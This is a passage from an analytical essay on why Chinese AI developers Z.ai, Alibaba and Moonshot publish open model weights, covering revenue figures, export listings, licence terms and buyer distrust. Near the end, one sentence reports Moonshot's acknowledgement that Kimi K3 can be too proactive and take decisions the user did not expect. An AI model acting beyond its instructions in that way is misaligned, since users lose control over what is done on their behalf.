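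Li's first reason for opening the models was research, which he called the company's top priority, and he went on to cite fame and the example of DeepSeek. These reasons are hard to separate. Li said Chinese technology media follow what prominent Americans post about AI models, and that Z.ai could not join that conversation without publishing its own models. When he spoke of being accepted, he seems to have meant getting noticed as much as winning customers.

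Z.ai had already tried an easier way to reassure overseas customers. Its overseas platform runs on servers in Singapore, and Li works for a Singaporean company. He said Z.ai keeps overseas customers' data outside China and tightens its privacy policy every month, but American companies still stayed away because they want their data in the United States. The worked example in the first section predicts that a promise of this kind would not be enough.

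### Two events in four days

Z.ai openly released GLM-130B, its first model with more than 100 billion parameters, in 2022, but its 2024 flagship was closed, as Li himself has said. On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company and nine subsidiaries on its Entity List, the register of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. The department said their AI research served China's military modernisation, a claim the company disputed. DeepSeek released R1 four days later. In July Z.ai launched GLM-4.5, a flagship with 355 billion parameters, and published its weights immediately. It has also published the weights of later flagships.

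Either event could have produced that change. The Entity List does not forbid Americans to buy from a listed company, but a cautious legal department may refuse to sign a contract with one. Downloading a file under a free licence involves no contract with the developer, so the listing made open weights more useful as a way around distrust. The listing could also have made chips harder to get, leaving Z.ai keener for others to serve its models. R1's success showed every Chinese laboratory that an open release could make a little-known company world-famous within days. The six-month gap before GLM-4.5 fits both explanations, because training a large model takes months.

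Li said the launch of R1 taught Z.ai that a company could become famous by opening its model and still earn money from the API. He did not mention the Entity List. In its draft Hong Kong prospectus, Z.ai told investors that being on the Entity List had caused no material harm because the company had not relied on controlled American items. Z.ai had an obvious interest in reassuring investors, and Li spoke of using both Nvidia and Chinese chips. Both statements may be true if Z.ai rents the Nvidia chips.

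Moonshot is a rough comparison. Its models were also closed in 2024, and it too turned to open weights after R1, but Washington did not list it when it listed Z.ai that January. This makes DeepSeek's example a more likely trigger for Z.ai's change than the listing, though the listing may have affected how much Z.ai expected to gain from following DeepSeek. Z.ai could also have learned from R1 how to solve a problem it already had, in which case the change would not have a single cause.

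The Information reported in mid-2025 that R1's release had set off a wave of interest in AI among China's city governments and businesses, and that this was part of the reason Z.ai's revenue had grown as much as fourfold in half a year. That growth came before GLM-4.5, the open flagship, but someone who saw only the annual figures could easily credit it to that model.

### What Z.ai was selling

Until 2026, most of Z.ai's revenue came from on-premises deployment, which means installing a model on the customer's own machines and adapting it to the customer's work. The rest came from cloud services, chiefly the API and a monthly subscription for programmers. The table draws on the prospectus, the 2025 totals in CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), and Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Second-half figures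 are the year's total minus the first half.

| Period | On-premises, million yuan | Cloud, million yuan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 26.8 | 18.1 | Flagship closed |
| Second half of 2024 | 237.1 | 30.4 | Flagship closed |
| First half of 2025 | 161.8 | 29.1 | Entity List and R1 in January |
| Second half of 2025 | about 372 | about 161 | GLM-4.5 opened in July |
| First half of 2026 | 128.7 | 825.2 | GLM-5.2 opened in June |

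On-premises work produced 174 million of Z.ai's 176 million yuan of gross profit in 2024. Publishing the flagship put that business at risk, because any contractor could now install the same model. Z.ai therefore could not say, as Liang could of DeepSeek, that publishing cost it nothing. Li said customers often asked why they should pay Z.ai when they could deploy the open version themselves.

Z.ai's revenue shifted from on-premises sales to the cloud after it opened the weights of its flagship model. In the first half of 2025, on-premises revenue was six times that of a year earlier, while cloud revenue had grown by about 60%. In the second half, on-premises revenue grew 57% year on year and cloud revenue more than fivefold. By the first half of 2026, on-premises sales were shrinking and the cloud brought in 86.5% of revenue.

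Z.ai attributes the fall in on-premises revenue to its decision to take on fewer such projects and to customers moving to the API. Both explanations are plausible, but free weights may also have let competitors do the installing, a cause the company has no reason to advertise. Li described this happening with DeepSeek's models, which other firms install for Chinese customers. Z.ai's accounts don't show how much each cause contributed.

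The growth of the cloud business is more surprising, since any host could serve GLM and undercut Z.ai. Li said the company had to sell something on top of the model, such as faster answers and built-in search. He thought the subscription worked best because users pay a flat fee and stop counting tokens, which keeps them from leaving. Z.ai even raised its prices, roughly doubling the average price of its API between the start of 2026 and the end of August. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) attributes the increases to strong demand and limited computing capacity.

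Z.ai gives away the model and charges for the service around it, which looks much like the complement explanation on a small scale. Li describes this as expanding the cake first and then taking a bite. Z.ai is also short of chips, but it responded to that by raising prices.

### Buyers who refuse every cloud

Z.ai has an on-premises business because many Chinese companies will not send their data to anyone. Li said his technology and media customers in China mostly accept an API and choose by performance and price, while others must run the model on their own chips and will not send data to Z.ai, or even to Alibaba. This second group includes banks and state firms, but internet and technology firms accounted for more than half of Z.ai's on-premises revenue from 2022 to 2024, according to GF Securities' broker report *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界* (2026).

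Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* draws on a month of conversations with AI founders and people in cloud companies and the public sector. Nearly everyone who discussed company policy said their employer barred private data from cloud AI systems, whether American or Chinese. A manager at a Chinese cloud firm complained that companies often fail to honour contracts and that everybody knows data leaks. These were conversations rather than a survey, and the author thinks cost probably explains open models better than trust does. One interviewee attributed open release to *neijuan*, the ruinous competition that also drives Chinese firms to cut prices. Still, the bans match what Li hears from his customers, and Z.ai's own accounts show that companies paid hundreds of millions of yuan to keep their data in-house.

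The suppliers and the buyers are both Chinese, so the supplier's nationality cannot explain this. Buyers may worry about leaks, weak courts or a supplier that competes with them. Zhipu's prospectus presents the last worry as a reason to choose Zhipu. It says some companies avoid AI from a technology giant because its other businesses compete with theirs or because they fear being drawn into its sphere of influence, and that they prefer a firm that only makes models.

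A developer's conduct can also cause distrust. In September 2026 Z.ai apologised over a dispute about how it had handled data. TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) reported that it then published the source code of ZCode, its programming assistant, and was planning controls to stop its cloud platform from retaining customers' data. Outsiders can read the code to see what ZCode collects and sends, but they have no similar way to check what Z.ai's servers keep, so customers have to rely on the company's promise about that.

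Chinese buyers' caution explains why Z.ai sold on-premises models, but not why it published its flagship. A customer worried only about data can run a copy on its own machines without the model being public. Z.ai earned 264 million yuan in 2024 by installing models under contract while its flagship was closed.

A wary Chinese bank will sign a contract with Z.ai and let its engineers in, but a wary American bank that also distrusts China would probably avoid the company altogether. The sales figures are consistent with this. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai's on-premises revenue was 143 million yuan in mainland China, 17.9 million in Southeast Asia and 0.86 million (about $120,000) everywhere else, including the United States. Few American companies can have bought an installed model from Z.ai, and publishing the weights gave them a way to get one without a contract.

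### American use and Chinese revenue

Western companies did take up the open models. Databricks, an American data and AI platform, reported that GLM models accounted for more than 60% of the tokens its customers used on open-weight models as of 2 November 2026, according to Yicai's *智谱MaaS平台开发者数量突破1000万 GLM开源模型Token调用占比超60%* (2026). The figure covers only one platform and excludes closed models, which may well handle most of its traffic. It does show American businesses using a sanctioned company's models through an American host, much as Li had described. These customers pay Databricks, and the report mentions no payment to Z.ai.

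Li said that the United States produced half of Z.ai's overseas revenue, although India had more users, because Americans buy the more expensive subscriptions. This seems to conflict with his claim that Americans do not accept the API. Most likely, individual programmers subscribe while their employers refuse to use the API, though he did not say so.

The sums were small at the time. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that by late 2025 the programming subscription had 150,000 paying developers in 184 countries and brought in more than 100 million yuan a year. Even if all of that had come from abroad, and half of it from the United States, the American share would have been around $7 million. CGTN also reported that 11.6% of Z.ai's total revenue in the first half of 2025 came from overseas, but in the prospectus this figure is the overseas share of on-premises revenue only.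 Zhipu did not break down cloud revenue by country, and its accounts for the first half of 2026 contain no geographical figures. American customers could have provided a large part of the 825 million yuan of cloud revenue in that period, or very little.

Westerners who do pay Z.ai may well be drawn by price rather than trust. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, described the June release as part of a Chinese effort to win users displaced by rising American prices. Z.ai's subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. Nolan suggests that American laboratories may have found the limit of what customers will pay for the newest model.

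Recognition abroad may have helped Z.ai more in China than elsewhere. Li admitted that the company used to neglect the rest of the world because it expected to sell directly to Chinese enterprises, and then found that those enterprises cared about its global reputation. Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026) summarises an earnings call in which management said that nine of China's ten largest internet companies were using GLM by March 2026. Nobody has measured how many of them adopted it because of what Americans were saying about it. The model also improved over the same months, which would have attracted customers anyway.

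Investors were a bigger source of money than customers. Z.ai's shares jumped when it opened GLM-5.2, according to Chang. In July 2026 the company sold new shares at HK$1,588 each, nearly 14 times the price at its January listing. The sale raised about 27 billion yuan, more than 28 times its revenue for the previous six months. Investors had other reasons for enthusiasm besides open release, but a firm that can raise this much can afford to let American hosts keep the income from its models for quite a while.

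Z.ai is also looking for a way into Western markets without publishing model weights. In March 2026 it began exploring deals in which overseas hosts would offer its closed models and share the revenue from each call. Management said this would speed up adoption and move some of the computing off Z.ai's own chips. If the hosts did not pass prompts to Z.ai, such deals would address the American objection to sending it data, even with the weights kept closed. Buyers would still risk being cut off. Success would count against Li's claim that a Chinese developer has to be open to be accepted.

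Z.ai has already changed its order of release. Li said in 2025 that the company published a model's weights within hours of finishing its training and evaluation. With GLM-5.4, in November 2026, paying subscribers got the model first. The API was to follow after a safety assessment, and the company said only that it planned to publish the weights responsibly, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). A short delay matters little to a distrustful buyer, but if the gap grows, the companies Li was trying to reach will have only an older model while those willing to pay Z.ai directly use the new one.

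## Alibaba's Qwen: free models that sell cloud computing

Z.ai had to build a paid service around a model it was already giving away. Alibaba, an e-commerce group with China's largest cloud business, had cloud computing to sell alongside its Qwen models when it began publishing them in 2023. If the complement explanation fits any Chinese developer, it should fit Alibaba.

Alibaba's executives describe their motives in much the same terms. Kotasthane and colleagues quote the chairman, Joe Tsai, as saying that open source benefits the company because "it will drive demand for AI, it will drive training needs". He expected this to lead to a lot of demand for inference, the running of finished models. At the World Government Summit in 2026 he contrasted "pure-play model developers", which struggle to make money from open models, with companies such as Alibaba and Google that sell everything from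 cloud infrastructure to applications. According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), chief executive Eddie Wu argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing once their products launch.

None of these remarks mentions foreign distrust. But both men speak for a publicly traded company, whose investors would rather hear that a free product brings in business than that foreigners would otherwise refuse to use it.

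### From a free download to a cloud bill

Alibaba earns nothing when someone downloads an open Qwen model, but it sells the computing and storage that the user may need later. For example, a retailer that wants to automate its customer service might first try a small Qwen model on a computer it already owns, which costs almost nothing and may persuade it to go ahead. It then rents chips for a few days to train the model on its products. Once the service is live, the retailer rents chips continuously, because the model has to answer customers at all hours. It will probably keep its customer records with the same provider, because moving data between clouds is slow and costs money.

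Not everyone who tries Qwen adds to Alibaba's cloud sales. Some customers own enough chips to run it themselves, and some find that the model isn't good enough. Others would have rented from Alibaba anyway, perhaps to run DeepSeek's models, which Alibaba can host under their licence without having paid to train them. Alibaba loses the most sales because Qwen's weights run just as well on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.

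Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a free model leads 1,000 companies to start projects they would otherwise have dropped, and half of them end up renting chips for 100 a year each. That is 50,000 of new business for cloud companies. If Alibaba wins 40% of it, it takes in 20,000. Its cloud unit had an adjusted operating margin of 14.5% in the quarter to September 2026, according to 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, so it would keep about 2,900. Publishing pays if Alibaba would have earned less than that by keeping the model closed and selling access. If the 1,000 companies are American and Alibaba wins only 2% of their business, it keeps 145, and its competitors get nearly all the benefit of a model they did not train. (New customers may be more profitable than the average, since the data centres already exist, but that would raise both figures.)

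American use of Qwen looks like the second case. The Wire China reported in late 2025 that Airbnb preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because, as its chief executive put it, Qwen was "fast and cheap". If Airbnb runs the model on an American cloud, Alibaba gets no revenue from it. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released a tool for customising open models, including eight Qwen models. Any fees for the tool go to Thinking Machines.

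The Wire China also cited a July 2025 survey by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, in which up to 82% of users were open to Chinese models provided they ran on infrastructure outside China. Survey answers are a poor guide to what respondents' employers will buy. But open weights meet the users' condition, so the survey supports the credibility explanation among buyers. It is discouraging for Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba could in principle meet the condition with a data centre abroad, but Z.ai tried that in Singapore, and Li said American companies still stayed away.

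Open release abroad therefore earns Alibaba little cloud revenue, though it may also lose it few sales, since wary foreigners would not have bought access to a closed Qwen either. Alibaba also can't restrict a published file to China, so the foreign audience may simply be a side effect of a strategy aimed at Chinese customers. A reputation overseas also impresses those customers, as Z.ai noticed too.

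### How much of the cloud's growth comes from models

Kotasthane and colleagues point to Alibaba's accounts as evidence that the strategy works. Cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the September 2025 quarter, which they attribute in significant part to developers who build on free Qwen models and pay for Alibaba's infrastructure. Growth has since sped up. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) put the cloud segment's revenue at 60.97 billion yuan, about $9.1 billion, in the September 2026 quarter. Sales to outside customers rose 64%. According to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*, Alibaba attributed this rise largely to the adoption of AI-related products.

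Those AI products brought in 17.92 billion yuan, according to 程, or 29% of the segment's revenue. Their revenue was more than doubling each year, so they must have contributed at least 9 billion yuan, or two-fifths, of the segment's growth of about 21 billion.

It is unclear how much of this comes from free models. "AI-related products" covers chip rental as well as access to models, and AI Directory, summarising a Financial Times report from April 2026, wrote that Alibaba already earned much of its AI cloud revenue by renting out graphics processors. Customers who rent them may be running Qwen, DeepSeek or a model of their own. Some of the rest comes from Qwen models that Alibaba has never published. But the retailer's spending on storage and databases probably doesn't count as AI revenue, even if a free model brought it to Alibaba. The share due to open Qwen models could therefore be very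 small, or larger than the AI category suggests.

The timing of the growth doesn't narrow down its cause. Alibaba's AI-related revenue has more than doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row, starting in the quarter to September 2023. Growth stayed above 100% both when the company's best model was available for download and when it wasn't, which was most of the time.

### Which models Alibaba kept back

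By 2024, the Qwen team had separated its open models from larger closed ones, and models with "Max" in their names were available only through Alibaba's own services, according to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. The exception was the launch of Qwen3 in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1, when Alibaba said that all the models were open source (Fortune, 2025). Alibaba's retreat from open release was therefore less sudden than in Jordamøn's account, which dates it to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became the company's first major model to launch without published weights.

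The table lists the main releases. In the names, a number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Period | Weights published | Weights kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to early 2025 | Qwen-72B, Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen-Max-0428, Qwen2.5-Max |
| April 2025 | All Qwen3 models then announced | None |
| September 2025 | | Qwen3-Max |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.7-Max |
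| August 2026 | A reduced version of Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | The full hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max |
| November and December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen4-Max |

The closures of spring 2026 were deliberate. Alibaba released three closed models within three days and promised to keep publishing others in "developer-friendly sizes". It also began charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report says that Alibaba put Zhou Jingren, formerly a top executive of its cloud business, in charge of AI after internal disagreements over strategy and the departure of senior members of the Qwen team. The company wanted to sell access to its models as well as rent out chips. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the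 wider trend to Chinese AI teams' need to make money. Small open models help them sell overseas and in robotics, but don't pay for the largest data centres.

On 13 August 2026, Alibaba released the weights of a top-tier model for the first time, about two weeks after Moonshot released those of Kimi K3. The model, Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters. The downloadable version handles only text, while the hosted version also accepts images, takes up to a million tokens by default and comes with built-in tools.

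Qwen3.8-Max also came with a new licence. Many Qwen3 models had been released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone host and sell the software. The new licence still allows most commercial use, but a company that sells access to models must first get permission from Qwen if its group's revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes the $50 million as the revenue of services built on the model. If the limit applies to group revenue, Amazon would need permission from the first day, whereas under the other reading it would need permission only once its services built on the model passed $50 million.

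### The pattern against the explanations

Alibaba's record is hard to reconcile with the credibility explanation, because the company has usually kept its best model for a hosted service that distrustful buyers won't use. Alibaba might want only foreign customers for whom a small model is enough, as it may have been for Airbnb. The credibility explanation could then account for the small models, but not for why Alibaba would give up foreign demand for the large ones.

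The new licence also weakens the commitment. A European bank that relies on a large local host for Qwen3.8-Max could be cut off if Alibaba can withdraw that host's permission. The bank can avoid this by running the weights itself, but the full version needs at least two of the most powerful current servers.

The complement explanation does better. It predicts that a company will release good models but not its best, and will limit rival clouds, and Alibaba did both. But in its simplest form, the cloud argument is that free models make people rent chips to run them. That suggests Alibaba should open its biggest models, because hardly anyone can run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters without renting hardware. Instead, Alibaba has mostly opened the models that need the cloud least. According to 东方财富网's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026), a compressed version of Qwen4-35B-A3B, published on 4 December,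 runs on a single graphics card.

The small models make more sense as samples. A developer gets used to Qwen at home, then pays for a bigger Qwen or for the same one at scale. This is Wu's version of the argument. Alibaba offered Qwen4-35B-A3B as a hosted service on its own Zhenwu chips the day it published the weights. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes the open model as designed for local deployment and coding, uses that programmers try out before their company signs a contract.

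For its big models, Alibaba has to worry about rival clouds. The licence covers rivals that sell ready-made access to Qwen3.8-Max, but it appears to do little about customers who rent bare machines from Amazon and install the weights there. Moonshot attached similar conditions to Kimi K3 without having a general cloud business to defend, so the licence terms alone don't prove that cloud sales were Alibaba's motive.

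The catch-up explanation fits part of 2026 if the relevant rivals are Chinese. The closed Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, and Alibaba opened its successor only after Kimi K3 had appeared. But the explanation doesn't fit November, when Alibaba closed its top tier again with Qwen4-Max despite mixed results. According to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, the model scored 75.7 on one coding test, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 59.6 for Opus and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. The explanation also doesn't fit 2024 and 2025, when Alibaba kept its Max models closed although it was plainly behind the Americans.

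None of the three explanations accounts well for the August release. Perhaps a closed model of similar quality would have sold badly once Kimi K3 was downloadable, so Alibaba gave up less revenue than usual by publishing. That would be consistent with the complement explanation, though it also makes the release look like an answer to a competitor. Alibaba charged $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max and, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, said it would open the small and medium Qwen4 models in turn. The first followed within three weeks, so Alibaba has returned for now to selling access to its Max model and publishing smaller ones. It had also tested the Qwen4 design in an open model, publishing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August as a preview, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026).

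### Chinese industry as the complement

Looking only at Alibaba may be too narrow. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treats open models as part of a national strategy. In effect, the free models in this account help sell the output of China's factories and its hardware, as Qwen helps sell Alibaba's cloud computing.

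The paper describes two cycles. In the digital one, free models attract developers, who adapt them and publish the results. This improves the next models, which attract more developers. In late 2025, for example, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had built on one of Alibaba's. In the physical cycle, factories, warehouses and robots use cheap models and generate data that can't be scraped from the internet, which is then used to improve the models. Small models connect the two cycles, because a factory can adapt one to a single task, such as spotting faulty parts, without the most advanced chips. To illustrate the potential gains, Luong cites a factory in Guangdong where AI working from camera data cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan a year.

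The argument explains why small models matter so much, and Alibaba's partial closing doesn't weaken it. Its weakness is the question of who would pay. Alibaba has no reason to value the benefit that ByteDance or a car-parts maker gets from a Qwen model, however good it is for China, so someone acting for the country would have to make up the difference. Luong points to sustained state support, including cheap electricity for data centres and millions of dollars that Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested in open-source AI. ChinaTalk wrote a few weeks later that official praise for open source had not come with funding. ChinaTalk seems closer to the truth, because millions of dollars cover little of the cost of training a leading model. Subsidies for electricity or for using AI help firms with closed models just as much.

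Open weights also leave a gap in the physical cycle. A factory that runs Qwen on its own machines sends nothing back to Alibaba, so its data can improve only its own copy. The data can improve China's models generally only if the factory shares it, and Luong quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complaining in April 2025 that the country's good data was "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has set up data registries and lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which might encourage them to share it but might equally encourage them to hold on to it.

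Abroad, the national argument has the same weakness as Alibaba's, because users can run the free models without buying the complement. An American company that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips in Virginia buys no Chinese hardware. Kotasthane and colleagues also count energy as a complement, since China dominates the manufacture of solar panels and more AI means more demand for electricity. But ChatGPT uses electricity too, and the extra demand from Chinese models doesn't have to be met with Chinese panels.

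### Signs of a plan

Kotasthane and colleagues quote the *Two Loops* paper as calling China's approach "a coherent doctrine" rather than a second-best response to export controls. The paper's introduction is more careful and leaves open whether China chose openness or adapted to necessity. The benefits of openness can make it look like a deliberate strategy in hindsight, even if it began as an adaptation.

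The dates give some support to both views. Beijing's 2017 AI plan promoted open-source platforms five years before ChatGPT. In ChinaTalk's account, the firms released open models first and officials took up the phrase after seeing the approach work. Both can be true if the state favoured open software in general and each company decided, for its own reasons, to apply the idea to model weights. Alibaba did not act much like a firm carrying out a doctrine in early 2025. Tsai recalled that after DeepSeek's breakthrough the AI team cancelled its holidays and slept at the office until it had a competitive model to ship.

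If Alibaba had planned to use open models to sell cloud computing, it would have records from before the releases, such as forecasts of the cloud business an open model would bring in or targets for turning Qwen users into paying customers. It could also compare new cloud accounts after open and closed releases, and link accounts to the models their owners started with. If it has never done this, Tsai's account is more likely a later justification, since his summit remarks came more than two years after the first open Qwen model. A decision to publish Qwen3.8-Max made in the two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3 would point to rivalry.

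The best evidence of state direction would be grants or computing vouchers that firms lose if they keep their weights closed, or contracts that oblige subsidised factories to share data with model developers. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max, eight months after the *Two Loops* paper appeared, makes a standing instruction to publish flagships unlikely. Its actions so far are equally consistent with a state policy of keeping only small models open and with a company pursuing its own cloud sales, so only documents could show which explanation is right.

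## Moonshot's Kimi: from a near-free licence to agreements with large hosts

Alibaba can hope that a free model will bring customers to its cloud, but Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, has no large cloud business. It sells subscriptions and API access, so a company that hosts a Kimi model competes for much of Moonshot's revenue. In July 2025 almost anyone could sell access to Kimi K2 without paying Moonshot. A year later Moonshot published the much larger Kimi K3 on terms that require big hosts to sign an agreement with it first.

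### How Yang Zhilin changed his mind

Yang Zhilin said in a 2024 interview that opening a leading model would very likely be irrational. He thought open AI models lacked the main strength of open-source software, which is that anyone can contribute. A few developers still did the work, he argued, and many outside contributions had never been tested with enough computing power to show that they helped. He expected closed developers to attract the talent and the money and end up ahead. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin* translates the whole conversation, which Tencent News published on 29 February 2024, slightly earlier than the date Kotasthane and colleagues give.

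At the time, Moonshot had little need to reassure wary companies. Yang said it had decided from the first day to sell to consumers rather than businesses. He wanted users abroad because he believed no AGI company could last inside one protected regional market, but he did not connect this goal with open weights.

Accounts of what changed his mind differ. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the first, closed Kimi model did so badly that the company decided to open later ones. That is hard to reconcile with a November 2024 report, reproduced alongside the interviews, that the Kimi app had more than 36 million monthly users, though it may be true of developers outside China, few of whom had heard of Moonshot. The account in The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI?* (2025) fits the dates better. It says Moonshot lost momentum when DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, began opening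 its models after that, and recovered with K2 in July.

One of K2's engineers explained the decision to release its weights in a blog post, and Kellogg posted extracts in English in *fascinating blog by a developer on K2*. The engineer's first reason was reputation, since K2 would have had much less attention as a closed service. The second was help from volunteers, who within 24 hours had produced a compressed version and one that ran on Apple's machine-learning software, work the team was too small to do itself. The engineer considered the third reason more important than either, writing that publishing the weights forces a developer to meet a higher technical standard. A company with a closed chatbot can hide dozens of models and hand-built workflows behind one interface, but anyone who downloads the weights can find out what the model does without them.

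This is open release as a signal of skill, which is more convincing than open release as a signal of honesty (see the first section). The extracts do not mention foreigners who distrust China. Yang did not mention them either when an interviewer asked him in August 2025 whether openness was a belief or a market tactic. Kotasthane and colleagues report that he called it a mix of both. He said openness did not improve the underlying model but could bring in customers who built on it, such as a start-up training a specialised legal agent on K2. In March 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), he told a forum in Beijing that open models such as Kimi K2.5 were becoming a new standard, which hardware makers often had to use to prove that their products had improved.

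The catch-up explanation accounts for most of this. In early 2024 Yang ran one of China's most highly valued AI start-ups and expected closed models to win. A year later DeepSeek had overtaken Moonshot, which then released open weights, as Yang had said laggards do. K3 is harder to explain this way. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index at launch, third behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Taboga. Moonshot still trailed the Americans but was ahead of every Chinese rival, and it published the weights anyway, with new conditions.

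### Two licences, clause by clause

Both licences start from the wording of the MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1. For K2, Moonshot AI added one condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, raised the clause on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, using the term for software whose licence makes users show the maker's name. The condition required no payment, and it suited a company that had opened its model largely to become known.

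The K3 licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, keeps the display rule and adds a much stricter one for "Model as a Service", which it defines as giving outsiders access to the model, or to tools for training it further, with real control over the inputs. The definition excludes products that build the model into particular features and services that only relay requests to someone else's copy.

| Use | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
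|---|---|---|
| Inside a company | Free | Free |
| Built into a product for customers | Free; very large products must show the name | The same, unless the company or an affiliate runs a hosting business above the revenue limit |
| Selling access to the model, with group revenue of $20 million a year or less | Free; very large services must show the name | The same |
| Selling access to the model, with group revenue above $20 million a year | Free; very large services must show the name | Separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |

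Both licences set a $20 million revenue threshold, but K2's applied to a single product's monthly revenue, while K3's hosting rule counts the whole corporate group's revenue from any source over twelve months. Interconnected calls the K3 limit "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

The rule also applies to uses other than hosting. A group above the limit that sells model access anywhere in its business needs an agreement before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose, except internal use and use through Moonshot or one of its certified partners. Amazon, for instance, would need an agreement to put its own copy of K3 into a shopping assistant.

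Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". He also found that seven providers were selling K3 on OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The matching prices might reflect fees that the hosts owe Moonshot, or equally the cost of running such a large model, which leaves hosts little room to charge less. According to Interconnected, Moonshot probably gets a share of the hosts' revenue.

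Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer spends 100 a month on K3 and serving it costs 60. Moonshot keeps 40 if the customer uses its API. If the customer moves to a host, Moonshot gets nothing under K2's terms, but 20 under an agreement that gives it a fifth of the revenue. The agreement also brings in 20, rather than nothing, from a customer who would never have used Moonshot's API, such as an American bank that refuses to send data to China. Moonshot then loses 20 instead of 40 when a customer leaves for a host, and one new customer at a host makes up for that loss.

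The first section suggested that a developer could charge this fee without losing the trust of wary buyers. The new licence gives Moonshot a direct financial reason to care about buyers who distrust it, which DeepSeek doesn't have when an American host serves R1.

### What a wary buyer still gets

A buyer that runs K3 on its own machines keeps nearly all the protection that open weights can offer, because it signs nothing and the licence has no clause allowing Moonshot to revoke permission. Access to later models is less certain, since Chinese regulators have discussed limiting what foreigners can download.

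The licence's definition of "internal use" excludes any use that makes the model's outputs available to third parties, so a consultancy that sends a client a report drafted with K3 may not qualify. This makes no difference to most companies, because they don't sell access to models and their products are too small for the display rule. It could matter to a telecoms group whose cloud division resells models.

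Most companies, however, will need a host for a model as large as K3, and a large host's right to serve it depends on its agreement with Moonshot. The public licence does not set the terms of that agreement, which could expire or allow Moonshot to end it. If a host lost the right, its customers could still rent bare machines and install the weights under the exemption for internal use, but this would take time and engineers.

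Hosts can add their own restrictions. Databricks' terms for Kimi models call them "proprietary models developed by Moonshot" and forbid customers to use them, or their output, to build competing AI products. Databricks may also suspend a customer it reasonably suspects of breaking the rules. The K3 licence contains no such terms. The Databricks terms are undated and cover Kimi models in general, so they may predate K3, but they show that someone who rents an open model can have far fewer rights than someone who downloads it.

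A contract with Moonshot also exposes the host to action by its own government. Interconnected points out that officials might struggle in court to stop an American company from merely downloading a file, but signing an agreement with Moonshot is plainly doing business with it, which sanctions can prohibit. Moonshot therefore can't collect money from hosts in countries that distrust it without signing agreements that those countries can prohibit.

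Taboga reports that in 2026 Kimi disclosed a user's CV to an unrelated person. Using a domestic host would avoid this problem if the fault lay in Moonshot's service. Taboga also mentions Moonshot's acknowledgement that K3 can be too proactive when instructions are ambiguous, and may take decisions the user did not expect. That tendency probably comes from the weights, in which case it would appear on any host.

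### Was Moonshot short of chips?

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own service only and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Three days after the launch it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not serve the demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published the weights on the promised date. This sequence looks like the best available evidence for the compute-shortage explanation.

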